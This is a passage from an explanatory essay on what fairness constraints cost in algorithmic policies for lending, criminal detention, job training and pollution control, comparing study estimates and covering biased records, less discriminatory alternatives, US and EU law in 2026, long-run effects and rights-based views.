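|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart catheter | 0.362 (0.005) | 4.6 points | 0.357 (0.003) | 1.2 points |
| Email marketing | 0.184 (0.001) | 49.8 points | 0.183 (0.001) | 4.8 points |
| Stroke trial | 0.379 (0.003) | 6.7 points | 0.384 (0.002) | 3.7 points |

The brackets contain standard errors over ten runs. The fair rule did best on the stroke trial. On the marketing data, FairITR removed nine tenths of a very large disparity, while the share of customers who visited the website fell by only about 0.1 percentage points. But the choice of email made little difference to begin with, since all ten rules in the comparison scored between 0.1825 and 0.1840.

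### Scrubbers for power plants

A fairness constraint can also raise the budget needed for a given benefit. *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (Kim, Nethery and colleagues, 2026) examines which of 459 American coal-fired power plants should get scrubbers, which remove most of the sulphur dioxide from their emissions. The researchers linked the plants to 2.2 million Medicare records using a model of how wind carries pollution. The study's two groups are the quarter of postcode areas with the most poverty among older people and the other three quarters.

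An agency can't give a scrubber to one group alone, because the wind carries each plant's pollution to both groups. Almost every scrubber would save lives overall, but richer areas tend to benefit more. Kim and colleagues, like Viviano and Bradic, start from the Pareto frontier of group welfare. They then pick the policy with the smallest gap in health benefits. At the same budget, this policy saves fewer lives than one that maximises the total.

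The researchers then also required that the richer areas benefit at least as much as they would under the value-maximising policy with a budget of 20% of the cost of equipping every plant. The fair policy needed a budget of 30% to meet this requirement. When they based the requirement on a budget of 50%, the fair policy needed 60%. Equipping every plant would cost an estimated $48.8 billion, so the extra ten percentage points in each case come to about $4.9 billion.

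That is an upper limit on the extra cost, because Kim and colleagues tried budgets mostly in steps of ten percentage points, and a budget of 22% might have been enough. The guarantee also widened the gap between the groups, so the policy with the larger budget was less fair than the original fair policy. They did not calculate statistical uncertainty for the fair policies.

### What happened when researchers deleted the sensitive attribute

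In Broward County, leaving race out of the risk model did not measurably worsen its predictions on new data. But the model without race still produced the unequal detention rates of 39% and 18%.

The Swiss results depend on the outcome. For employment over the full 31 months, deleting sex and nationality reduced the tree's disparity from 0.459 to 0.266 and lowered employment by 0.027 months. The fairness adjustment then reduced the disparity to 0.077 without lowering employment further. When Bearth and colleagues learned policies for employment in the second year and in the final year of the data, deletion *increased* the disparity, from 0.263 to 0.379 and from 0.252 to 0.354, and also slightly lowered employment. The disparity rose because the tree then relied on age, earnings and education, which acted as proxies for the deleted attributes.

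Chen and colleagues ran several methods with and without the attribute. On the stroke trial, deleting it reduced one method's disparity from 22 points to 8. On the marketing data, the same method's disparity fell only from 50 points to 48, presumably because the rest of a customer's purchase history contains much the same information. Two of the four methods they tried on the heart-catheter data became less fair after the deletion. Value changed little in any of these tests.

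Two lending studies had different results. In *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025), deleting information from the model reduced the disparities and cut the lender's loss from $180,000 to $154,000. Removing information can't improve an optimal model, so the original must have been some way from optimal. Every model in the comparison lost money, so a lender that refused all applicants would have done better financially than any of them, and its approval rates would have been equal.

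*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) audits a financial technology company, with access to all the variables in its underwriting model. The model's risk estimates were wrong in ways related to race and gender, and a comparison of the profit on different groups' loans suggested that the errors favoured Black borrowers and men. Adding race and gender to the model would correct this, but would break American fair lending law. Leaving them out may therefore have a cost that the lender can't legally avoid, and the people who benefit aren't necessarily the ones the law was meant to protect.

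### The estimates side by side

| Study | Constraint | Change in value | Reported uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corbett-Davies and colleagues, detention | Equal detention rates | 9% more violent crime by released defendants | None |
| | Equal false positive rates | 7% more | None |
| Rodolfa and colleagues, four programmes | Equal recall | Less than 1 point of precision | p = 0.47 to 0.84 |
| *Fairness in Credit Scoring* | Error-rate gap below 0.2 | −4.9% of profit | None |
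| | No error-rate gap | More than −35% of profit | None |
| Fang and colleagues, mortgages | Equal approval rates | No change in accuracy (71.9%) | Standard deviation of 9.8 points over five runs |
| Frauen and colleagues, simulation | Action fairness | 1.24 to 1.03 (−17%) | ±0.03 and ±0.02 |
| Frauen and colleagues, health insurance | Action fairness | 0.137 to 0.130 (−5%) | ±0.005 and ±0.004 |
| Bearth and colleagues, flexible policy | Approximately equal programme shares | 18.174 to 18.152 months (−0.1%) | None |
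| Bearth and colleagues, tree | Approximately equal programme shares | 17.909 to 17.882 months (−0.2%) | None |
| Chen and colleagues, heart catheter | Approximately equal treatment rates | 0.362 to 0.357 (−1.4%) | Standard errors 0.005 and 0.003 |
| Chen and colleagues, email marketing | Approximately equal treatment rates | 0.184 to 0.183 (−0.5%) | Standard errors 0.001 and 0.001 |
| Chen and colleagues, stroke trial | Approximately equal treatment rates | 0.379 to 0.384 (+1.4%) | Standard errors 0.003 and 0.002 |
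| Kim and colleagues, power plants | Smallest gap in benefits, with a guarantee for richer areas | Budget of 30% instead of 20% | None |

The percentages have different baselines. The Swiss figures are shares of all employment, most of which would have occurred under any policy, whereas the credit figures are shares of a lender's profit. The table therefore doesn't show that the loss from fairness is hundreds of times larger in lending than in job training.

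### Why the results differ

The theory predicts some of the variation. In the mortgage data, men and women had similar credit records, so equal approval rates required almost no change in decisions. In Broward County, many more black than white defendants had high estimated risks, so equal rates required changing the decisions for about a tenth of the sample, releasing half of them and jailing the other half.

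The strictness of the fairness requirement matters at least as much. In the credit data, closing the last part of the error-rate gap cost several times more than closing all the rest. Most of the policies with very low costs did not achieve exact equality. FairITR left disparities of 1 to 5 percentage points, and the Swiss flexible policy still showed a statistically significant link between group and programme. Exact equality would cost the Swiss flexible policy at most 0.301 months, the loss from sending everyone to a computer course. Bearth and colleagues' figure of 0.022 months is for approximate equality only.

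The cost also depends on whether the policy may use the sensitive attribute. The Broward County estimates are for policies that can set a separate cut-off for each race. In the FairPol simulation, the policy cannot use the sensitive attribute, which helps explain why one group lost almost all of its benefit.

The effect of scarcity is harder to judge, because few of these studies varied it. The Swiss policies put every unemployed person on a programme, although caseworkers had places for only about a quarter of them. With a realistic limit, the main question would be who gets a place, and gains could differ much more between two people than between two courses for the same person.

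The value of a policy may also be nearly flat around the optimum. Most people in the Swiss data do about equally well after either of the two main courses, and the three marketing emails bring in similar numbers of visitors. Changing many decisions then lowers the policy's value only slightly. But choosing a treatment for each person also gains little over giving everyone the same one, so a low cost of fairness in such a case is not evidence that the cost would be low where the choice of treatment matters more.

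Many of the differences are no larger than the likely estimation error. The fair rule's lead of 0.005 on the stroke trial is about one and a half times its standard error, if the two rules' errors are independent. That standard error covers variation between runs, not between samples of patients. The loss in the Oregon data is equally uncertain. Among the estimates reported with a margin of error, only the fall from 1.24 to 1.03 is much larger than its margin, and it comes from a simulated population.

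## Can a fairness constraint cost nothing, or raise the value?

A fairness constraint can't raise the value when the fair and unrestricted policies are both true optima of the same class and the analyst scores them in the same population by the right measure of value. Real agencies rarely meet all these conditions. Estimation error alone can make a learned fair policy look better than a learned unrestricted one, but a constraint can also help for reasons that more data wouldn't remove. The recorded outcomes may be biased, the current policy may be poor, decisions may change the people who apply later, or the objective may leave out something people value.

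### When the records understate one group's benefit

Suppose that in the job-training programme the true effects are uniform from −1 to 3 in both groups, in thousands of dollars, but the records show B's effects 2 too low. This could happen if trained members of B often find work in small firms that don't report wages. The agency sees effects from −3 to 1 in B, as in the original example, so everything it calculates from its records is the same as before. The true values are different:

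| Policy | Share treated in A, in B | Recorded value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted, using the records | 75%, 25% | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| Equal treatment rates, using the records | 50%, 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Unrestricted, after adding 2 to B's records | 75%, 75% | 0.375 | 1.125 |

Equal treatment rates gain $125 per member of the population, although the records show a loss of $125. The constraint moves places from people in A who would gain $500 on average to people in B who appear to lose $500 but actually gain $1,500.

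Correcting the records improves the policy more than requiring equal treatment rates does. Equal rates give both groups the same threshold for treatment, but that threshold is a true effect of 1, which is too high, so people who would gain up to $1,000 go untreated. The corrected policy treats everyone who benefits. It also has equal treatment rates, so the cost of fairness is zero by the true measure. The learner missed the fair optimum only because its records were wrong.

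Equal rates raise the true value only if the records understate B's effects by more than $1,000, which is half the gap between the groups' recorded averages. If the records understate B's effects by b thousand dollars, equal rates change the true value by (b − 1)/8 thousand dollars per head. If the records instead overstate B's effects by $1,000, equal rates lose $250 per head, twice as much as with accurate records.

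Someone who knows the direction of the bias can usually correct for it. In this example, adding any amount above about $590 to B's recorded effects does better than equal rates. Even a large overestimate works, because treating all of B and the right people in A is worth $1,063 per head. An agency that doesn't know the size of the bias but believes the two groups are really alike can work out the correction by shifting B's recorded effects until they match A's.

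### When a constraint recovers the true optimum

A fairness constraint can sometimes correct completely for the bias in records. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) study a learner that predicts a yes-or-no outcome, such as success in a job. The records for group A are accurate, but those for group B omit some successes or list them as failures. They assume that the best rule selects the same share of each group and makes errors equally often in each, with the errors spread evenly.

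Suppose the best rule selects half of each group, and two thirds of the people it selects succeed. If two thirds of B's successes are missing from the records, the people in B whom the best rule selects have two recorded successes for every three failures. A learner without a fairness constraint therefore rejects everyone in B.

Equal opportunity requires the rule to select the same share of recorded successes in each group. A learner that rejected everyone in B would then also have to reject every recorded success in A, which causes too many errors when A is the larger group. The best rule still satisfies the constraint because B's successes go missing at random, so it selects the same share of those that remain.

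Let r be B's share of the population, η the best rule's error rate and β the share of B's successes that stay in the records. With enough data, the learner recovers the best rule if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0.

This holds whenever B is less than half of the population and η is below one third. If the records also omit some of B's failures and mislabel some successes, it still holds when B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third.

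The choice of constraint matters. Requiring equal treatment rates fails even when the best rule makes no errors. If that rule selects half of each group and half of B's successes are missing from the data, it selects only a third of the people in B's records, so it appears to violate the constraint. Equalized odds works when successes are missing, but not when they are recorded as failures, because selecting those people then looks like a false positive that occurs only in B. Reweighting, which counts each recorded success in B more heavily, corrects either problem alone but can fail when both occur.

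*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other constraints, other kinds of bias and arbitrary populations, provided that the best rule in the class is fair and robust. This condition matters because, if the groups really differ so that the best rule is not fair, the constraint leads the learner away from it. The argument is most convincing when there is outside evidence that the groups are alike. Blum and Stangl give the example of crimes that two groups commit at similar rates but for which the police arrest one group far more often.

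### Fairer models of equal value

An agency that isn't using the best available policy may be able to reduce disparity without losing any value. American law calls such an option a *less discriminatory alternative*. It belongs to the doctrine of disparate impact, which concerns rules that don't mention race or sex but still disadvantage one group. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) describes the usual steps of a court case:

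1. The plaintiff shows that the rule leads to systematically different outcomes for a protected group.
2. The defendant shows that the rule serves an important and legitimate business goal.
3. The plaintiff shows that another rule would serve the same goal with less disparity, and that the defendant could have found it without undue hardship.

Alternatives often exist because many models can be about equally accurate, which researchers call *model multiplicity*. Training usually involves random choices, such as which cases to train on and in what order. Two runs may disagree about many applicants near the cut-off, where a wrong decision lowers the value only slightly, and one run may happen to favour a group more than the other does.

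In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) measured how much models differ in accuracy and in the gap between groups' selection rates. They trained thousands of models of each type on samples of 3,000 people from three public data sets on income, employment and mortgages. The gap often differed by about 20 percentage points between the best and worst models, while accuracy nearly always differed by less than five. Choosing the model with the smallest gap therefore lowered accuracy only slightly in most cases. The main exception was one type of model for the mortgage data, where this choice might have lowered accuracy by about five percentage points.

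The gains from a longer search shrink quickly. If the models are independent draws, the chance that the next one has the smallest gap so far is 1/(t + 1) after t models, or 1 in 61 after 60. Hays and colleagues found that by then each further model reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point on average. They propose that a firm stop when the expected benefit of one more model is below its cost, and give a statistical bound the firm could show a court. Their models cost about $0.00004 each to train. Lenders often have hundreds of thousands of records or more, so their models would cost more and probably vary less.

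Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) prove in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that finding the best alternative is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. But they show that a firm with full knowledge of the population can efficiently get as close to the best alternative as it likes, so the difficulty of the search is a weak excuse for not looking for one.

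Laufer and colleagues also calculate when a rule can be replaced by one with equal selection rates without losing usefulness, which they measure as the true positive rate minus a multiple of the false positive rate. Take two groups of equal size in which 60% and 40% of people would repay a loan, and set the multiple to 1. Perfect prediction scores 1, but the groups' selection rates differ by 20 percentage points. The best rule with equal selection rates scores 0.8. Any existing rule that scores 0.8 or less therefore has an alternative that is at least as useful and has equal selection rates. For example, a rule that approves 75% of the people who would repay and 25% of those who would not scores only 0.5.

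This result is less encouraging than it looks, because the alternative may require knowing in advance who will repay. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic model may not achieve it. The frontier of group-specific cut-offs that Wilms and Heitz derived is a more realistic benchmark because it requires only estimated probabilities, but lenders usually can't lawfully apply those cut-offs.

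A plaintiff, by contrast, has the advantage of hindsight. Laufer and colleagues point out that, if no two applicants are identical, a rule that memorises the firm's old cases and approves every recent applicant is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no disparity among the recent applicants. They conclude that a court should judge an alternative by how it could reasonably be expected to perform on new people, and should be wary of a complicated model that beats a simple one only on past data.

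A firm that can make its current model fairer without losing profit could perhaps have used the same search to find a more profitable model. Once it has exhausted such improvements and reached the optimum, any further reduction in disparity lowers profit. But a firm that defends its disparities as necessary for accuracy should have to show that it has reached that point, and the evidence suggests that many firms haven't looked for these improvements.

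### The law in late 2026

The US federal government has retreated from disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases the lowest priority, and many have since rewritten their rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule on April 22, 2026 stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to the bureau's page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*. The rule took effect on July 21.

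The Education Department dropped its own disparate-impact standard in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026). The health department has also stopped using the standard (KFF, *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026).

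The disparate-impact doctrine survives in other areas of law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, includes the disparate-impact test in its text, so an agency can't remove it by regulation. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general announced that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

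For lending, it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. On October 29, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued to overturn the rule. Rouzer (2026) announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* on behalf of one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs.

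Rules that treat groups differently face even greater legal obstacles. American law generally forbids lenders from using race or sex in credit decisions, and since 1991 it has forbidden employers from setting different cut-offs for employment tests by race or sex. One exception let lenders create special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, but the CFPB's new rule bars race, colour, national origin and sex as criteria for these programmes. In August seven federal agencies also withdrew guidance from 2022 that had encouraged such programmes (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*).

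European Union law still forbids indirect discrimination. A neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Deciding whether the means are necessary raises much the same question about alternatives as the third step of an American case. The EU directives on race and sex extend to many goods and services, while those on age, religion, disability and sexual orientation apply only to employment.

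Separate cut-offs would usually count as direct discrimination in the EU as well. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that insurers could no longer charge men and women different premiums, even where their risks differed. Employers may favour the under-represented sex among equally qualified candidates, but they cannot do so automatically and must consider each candidate's circumstances.

Many of the fair policies that lose the least value, such as those with separate cut-offs for each group, would be illegal in lending or hiring in both the US and Europe. The relevant loss is therefore often that of policies that may not use the sensitive attribute. In the job-training example, that loss was three times as large.

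### When decisions change later applicants

A borrower's credit score improves if they repay a loan and falls if they default. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), Lydia Liu and colleagues asked whether fairness constraints help a disadvantaged group when these changes in credit scores are taken into account.

In their model, each person has a probability p of repaying. The lender gains from a repaid loan and loses more from a default, so it lends only when p is high enough. The borrower's score also rises after repayment and falls by more after a default. Liu and colleagues assume that the lender needs a higher p to profit than the borrower needs to benefit, so every loan the lender chooses to make raises the borrower's score on average. As the lender lends to a larger share of a group, the group's average score rises while the added borrowers are likely to repay, then falls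 when it reaches those who are not.

An invented example shows both outcomes. A lender gains 1 from repayment and loses 4 from default, so it lends when p is above 0.8. A borrower's score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after default, so a loan helps the borrower on average when p is above two thirds. In group A, p is uniform from 0.8 to 1, and in group B it is uniform from 0 to 1. The lender chooses the most profitable policy in each case:

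| Policy | Share of B that gets a loan | Average change in score per member of B |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 20% | +10.5 |
| Equal approval rates, groups of equal size | 33% | +12.5 |
| Equal approval rates, B a tenth of the population | 71% | −3.8 |

When the groups are the same size, equal approval rates help B as much as lending can, but A's approval rate falls from 100% to 33% and its average improvement falls from 52.5 points to 22.5. When B is small, the lender loses less money by raising B's approval rate than by turning away reliable borrowers in A. It then lends to people in B whose chance of repaying is as low as 29%, which leaves B worse off than with no loans.

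Liu and colleagues prove that requiring equal approval rates or equal opportunity can leave the disadvantaged group better off, unchanged or worse off, and that either constraint can cause harm where a profit-maximising lender would not. They also find that the constraints help in more cases if the lender underestimates that group's scores, a result that combines this argument with the one about biased records.

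Their model covers a single round of lending. Xueru Zhang and colleagues, in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (2020), follow a population over many rounds. The same constraint can shrink or widen the long-run gap between groups, depending partly on whether acceptance makes people more or less likely to qualify next time. A first loan may help someone build a business, for example, but easy approval may weaken the incentive to save.

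More recent work chooses policies for their long-term effects. Miriam Rateike, Isabel Valera and Patrick Forré, in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2024), model how today's decisions change people's characteristics at the next step. They look for a fixed policy that brings the population to a fair steady state from any starting point.

An agency that knows how its decisions change people can include the later outcomes in the policy value and maximise the total. A constraint on today's approval rates is at best an indirect way to do this. Without that knowledge, the agency has little reason to expect the constraint to help rather than harm. Long-run effects are therefore a good reason to measure what happens to borrowers, but a weak reason to adopt any particular constraint.

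### Asking people what they value

The objective may be too narrow. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) proposes asking people how they would trade efficiency against equity, then maximising a measure that includes both.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues' main example is a programme that would offer people free rides to court. Missing a court date can lead to arrest and weeks in jail. Ranking clients by benefit per dollar would get the most people to court, but it favours those who live near the courthouse, because their rides are cheaper. In Santa Clara County, California, Vietnamese clients tend to live further away than white clients. The researchers simulated the programme with 22,283 cases from the county public defender's office, assuming that rides cost $5 a mile and that everyone who gets a ride attends. With a budget of about $80,000, the most efficient policy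 would spend $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client.

Their alternative objective is

U(π) = average benefit − Σ_g λ_g × |average spending on group g − average spending overall|,

where λ_g is the weight on equal spending for group g. The benefit itself can include several aims, such as giving extra weight to people who often encounter the police and are therefore more likely to end up in jail after missing court. Because the penalty uses absolute values, a computer can find the best policy by linear programming, typically in a second or two for 1,000 kinds of client.

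The formula resembles the penalties that learning algorithms use to meet a constraint, but here the weight comes from people's preferences, and the size of the gap follows from that weight.

In the job-training example, suppose people would give up $2.50 per member of the population to close the gap in treatment rates by one percentage point:

| Policy | Gap in treatment rates | Policy value | Value after the penalty |
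|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted optimum | 50 points | $625 | $500 |
| Half the gap closed | 25 points | $594 | $531 |
| Equal treatment rates | 0 | $500 | $500 |

By this measure, strict equality is no better than ignoring the gap, and closing half the gap is best. If people would give up $4 for each point the gap narrows, strict equality would beat the unrestricted optimum by $75, so the constraint would raise the value as they define it. A policy that left a gap of 10 points would do slightly better still.

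Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 136 Americans to divide free rides to court in an imaginary place where half the residents are Black, half are white, and the Black residents live further from the courthouse. The vast majority accepted more missed court dates to give more rides to Black clients. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a similar poll of 144 people, in which only 19% chose the policy that minimised jail overall.

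The average respondent in the first poll gave about half of the rides to Black clients, which is what equal treatment rates would require, and Democrats and Republicans had similar averages. Individual answers varied widely within both parties, however. A single weight would misrepresent the views of many of the people it was meant to cover, and a small online poll about an imaginary county can't settle what Santa Clara should do. The respondents also didn't have to live with the consequences of their choices, and the people who would miss court and go to jail might have answered differently.

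### Constraints as rights

Some people will object that fairness shouldn't be traded for value at all. The philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished goals from *side constraints*, which limit what a person may do to promote those goals. Someone who accepts a side constraint against theft doesn't count the profit as a reason to steal. If fairness is a side constraint, the policies it rules out were never legitimate options, and the value lost by excluding them is no reason to use them.

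This view also explains why a poll may be the wrong tool. Ronald Dworkin argued that some preferences shouldn't count in decisions about the general welfare, in particular those about what *other* people should get. If a prejudiced majority wanted fewer rides for a minority, a method that maximised the majority's preferences would provide fewer. A right protects the minority whatever the majority wants. Awkwardly, Dworkin's argument would also exclude a generous wish to give more to a disadvantaged group, since that is a preference about other people too.

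Fixed constraints also have a practical advantage. An agency that may weigh fairness against efficiency can justify almost any disparity by giving fairness a low enough weight, and outsiders may find it hard to show that the weight is wrong. They can much more easily check whether the gap in treatment rates exceeds a fixed limit.

But the argument from rights supports some constraints better than others. It most naturally supports an individual's claim not to lose an opportunity because of their race or sex. That claim supports a ban on using the sensitive attribute, and it may count against equal treatment rates when a policy uses separate cut-offs to achieve them. In the job-training example, someone in A who would gain $900 loses a place that someone in B with the same gain would get. It is harder to say which individual has a right to equal rates between groups, especially when the extra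 places go to people whom the course doesn't help. A right to equal gains would be harder still to defend, since it can require levelling down.

Many philosophers accept that even a genuine right can give way when respecting it would be disastrous. Someone with this view would care about Corbett-Davies and colleagues' estimate that equal detention rates would increase violent crime by 9%, even if a 1% loss of profit would not matter to them. So one can treat fairness as a right and still measure its cost, as long as small gains in efficiency don't count as grounds for overriding it.
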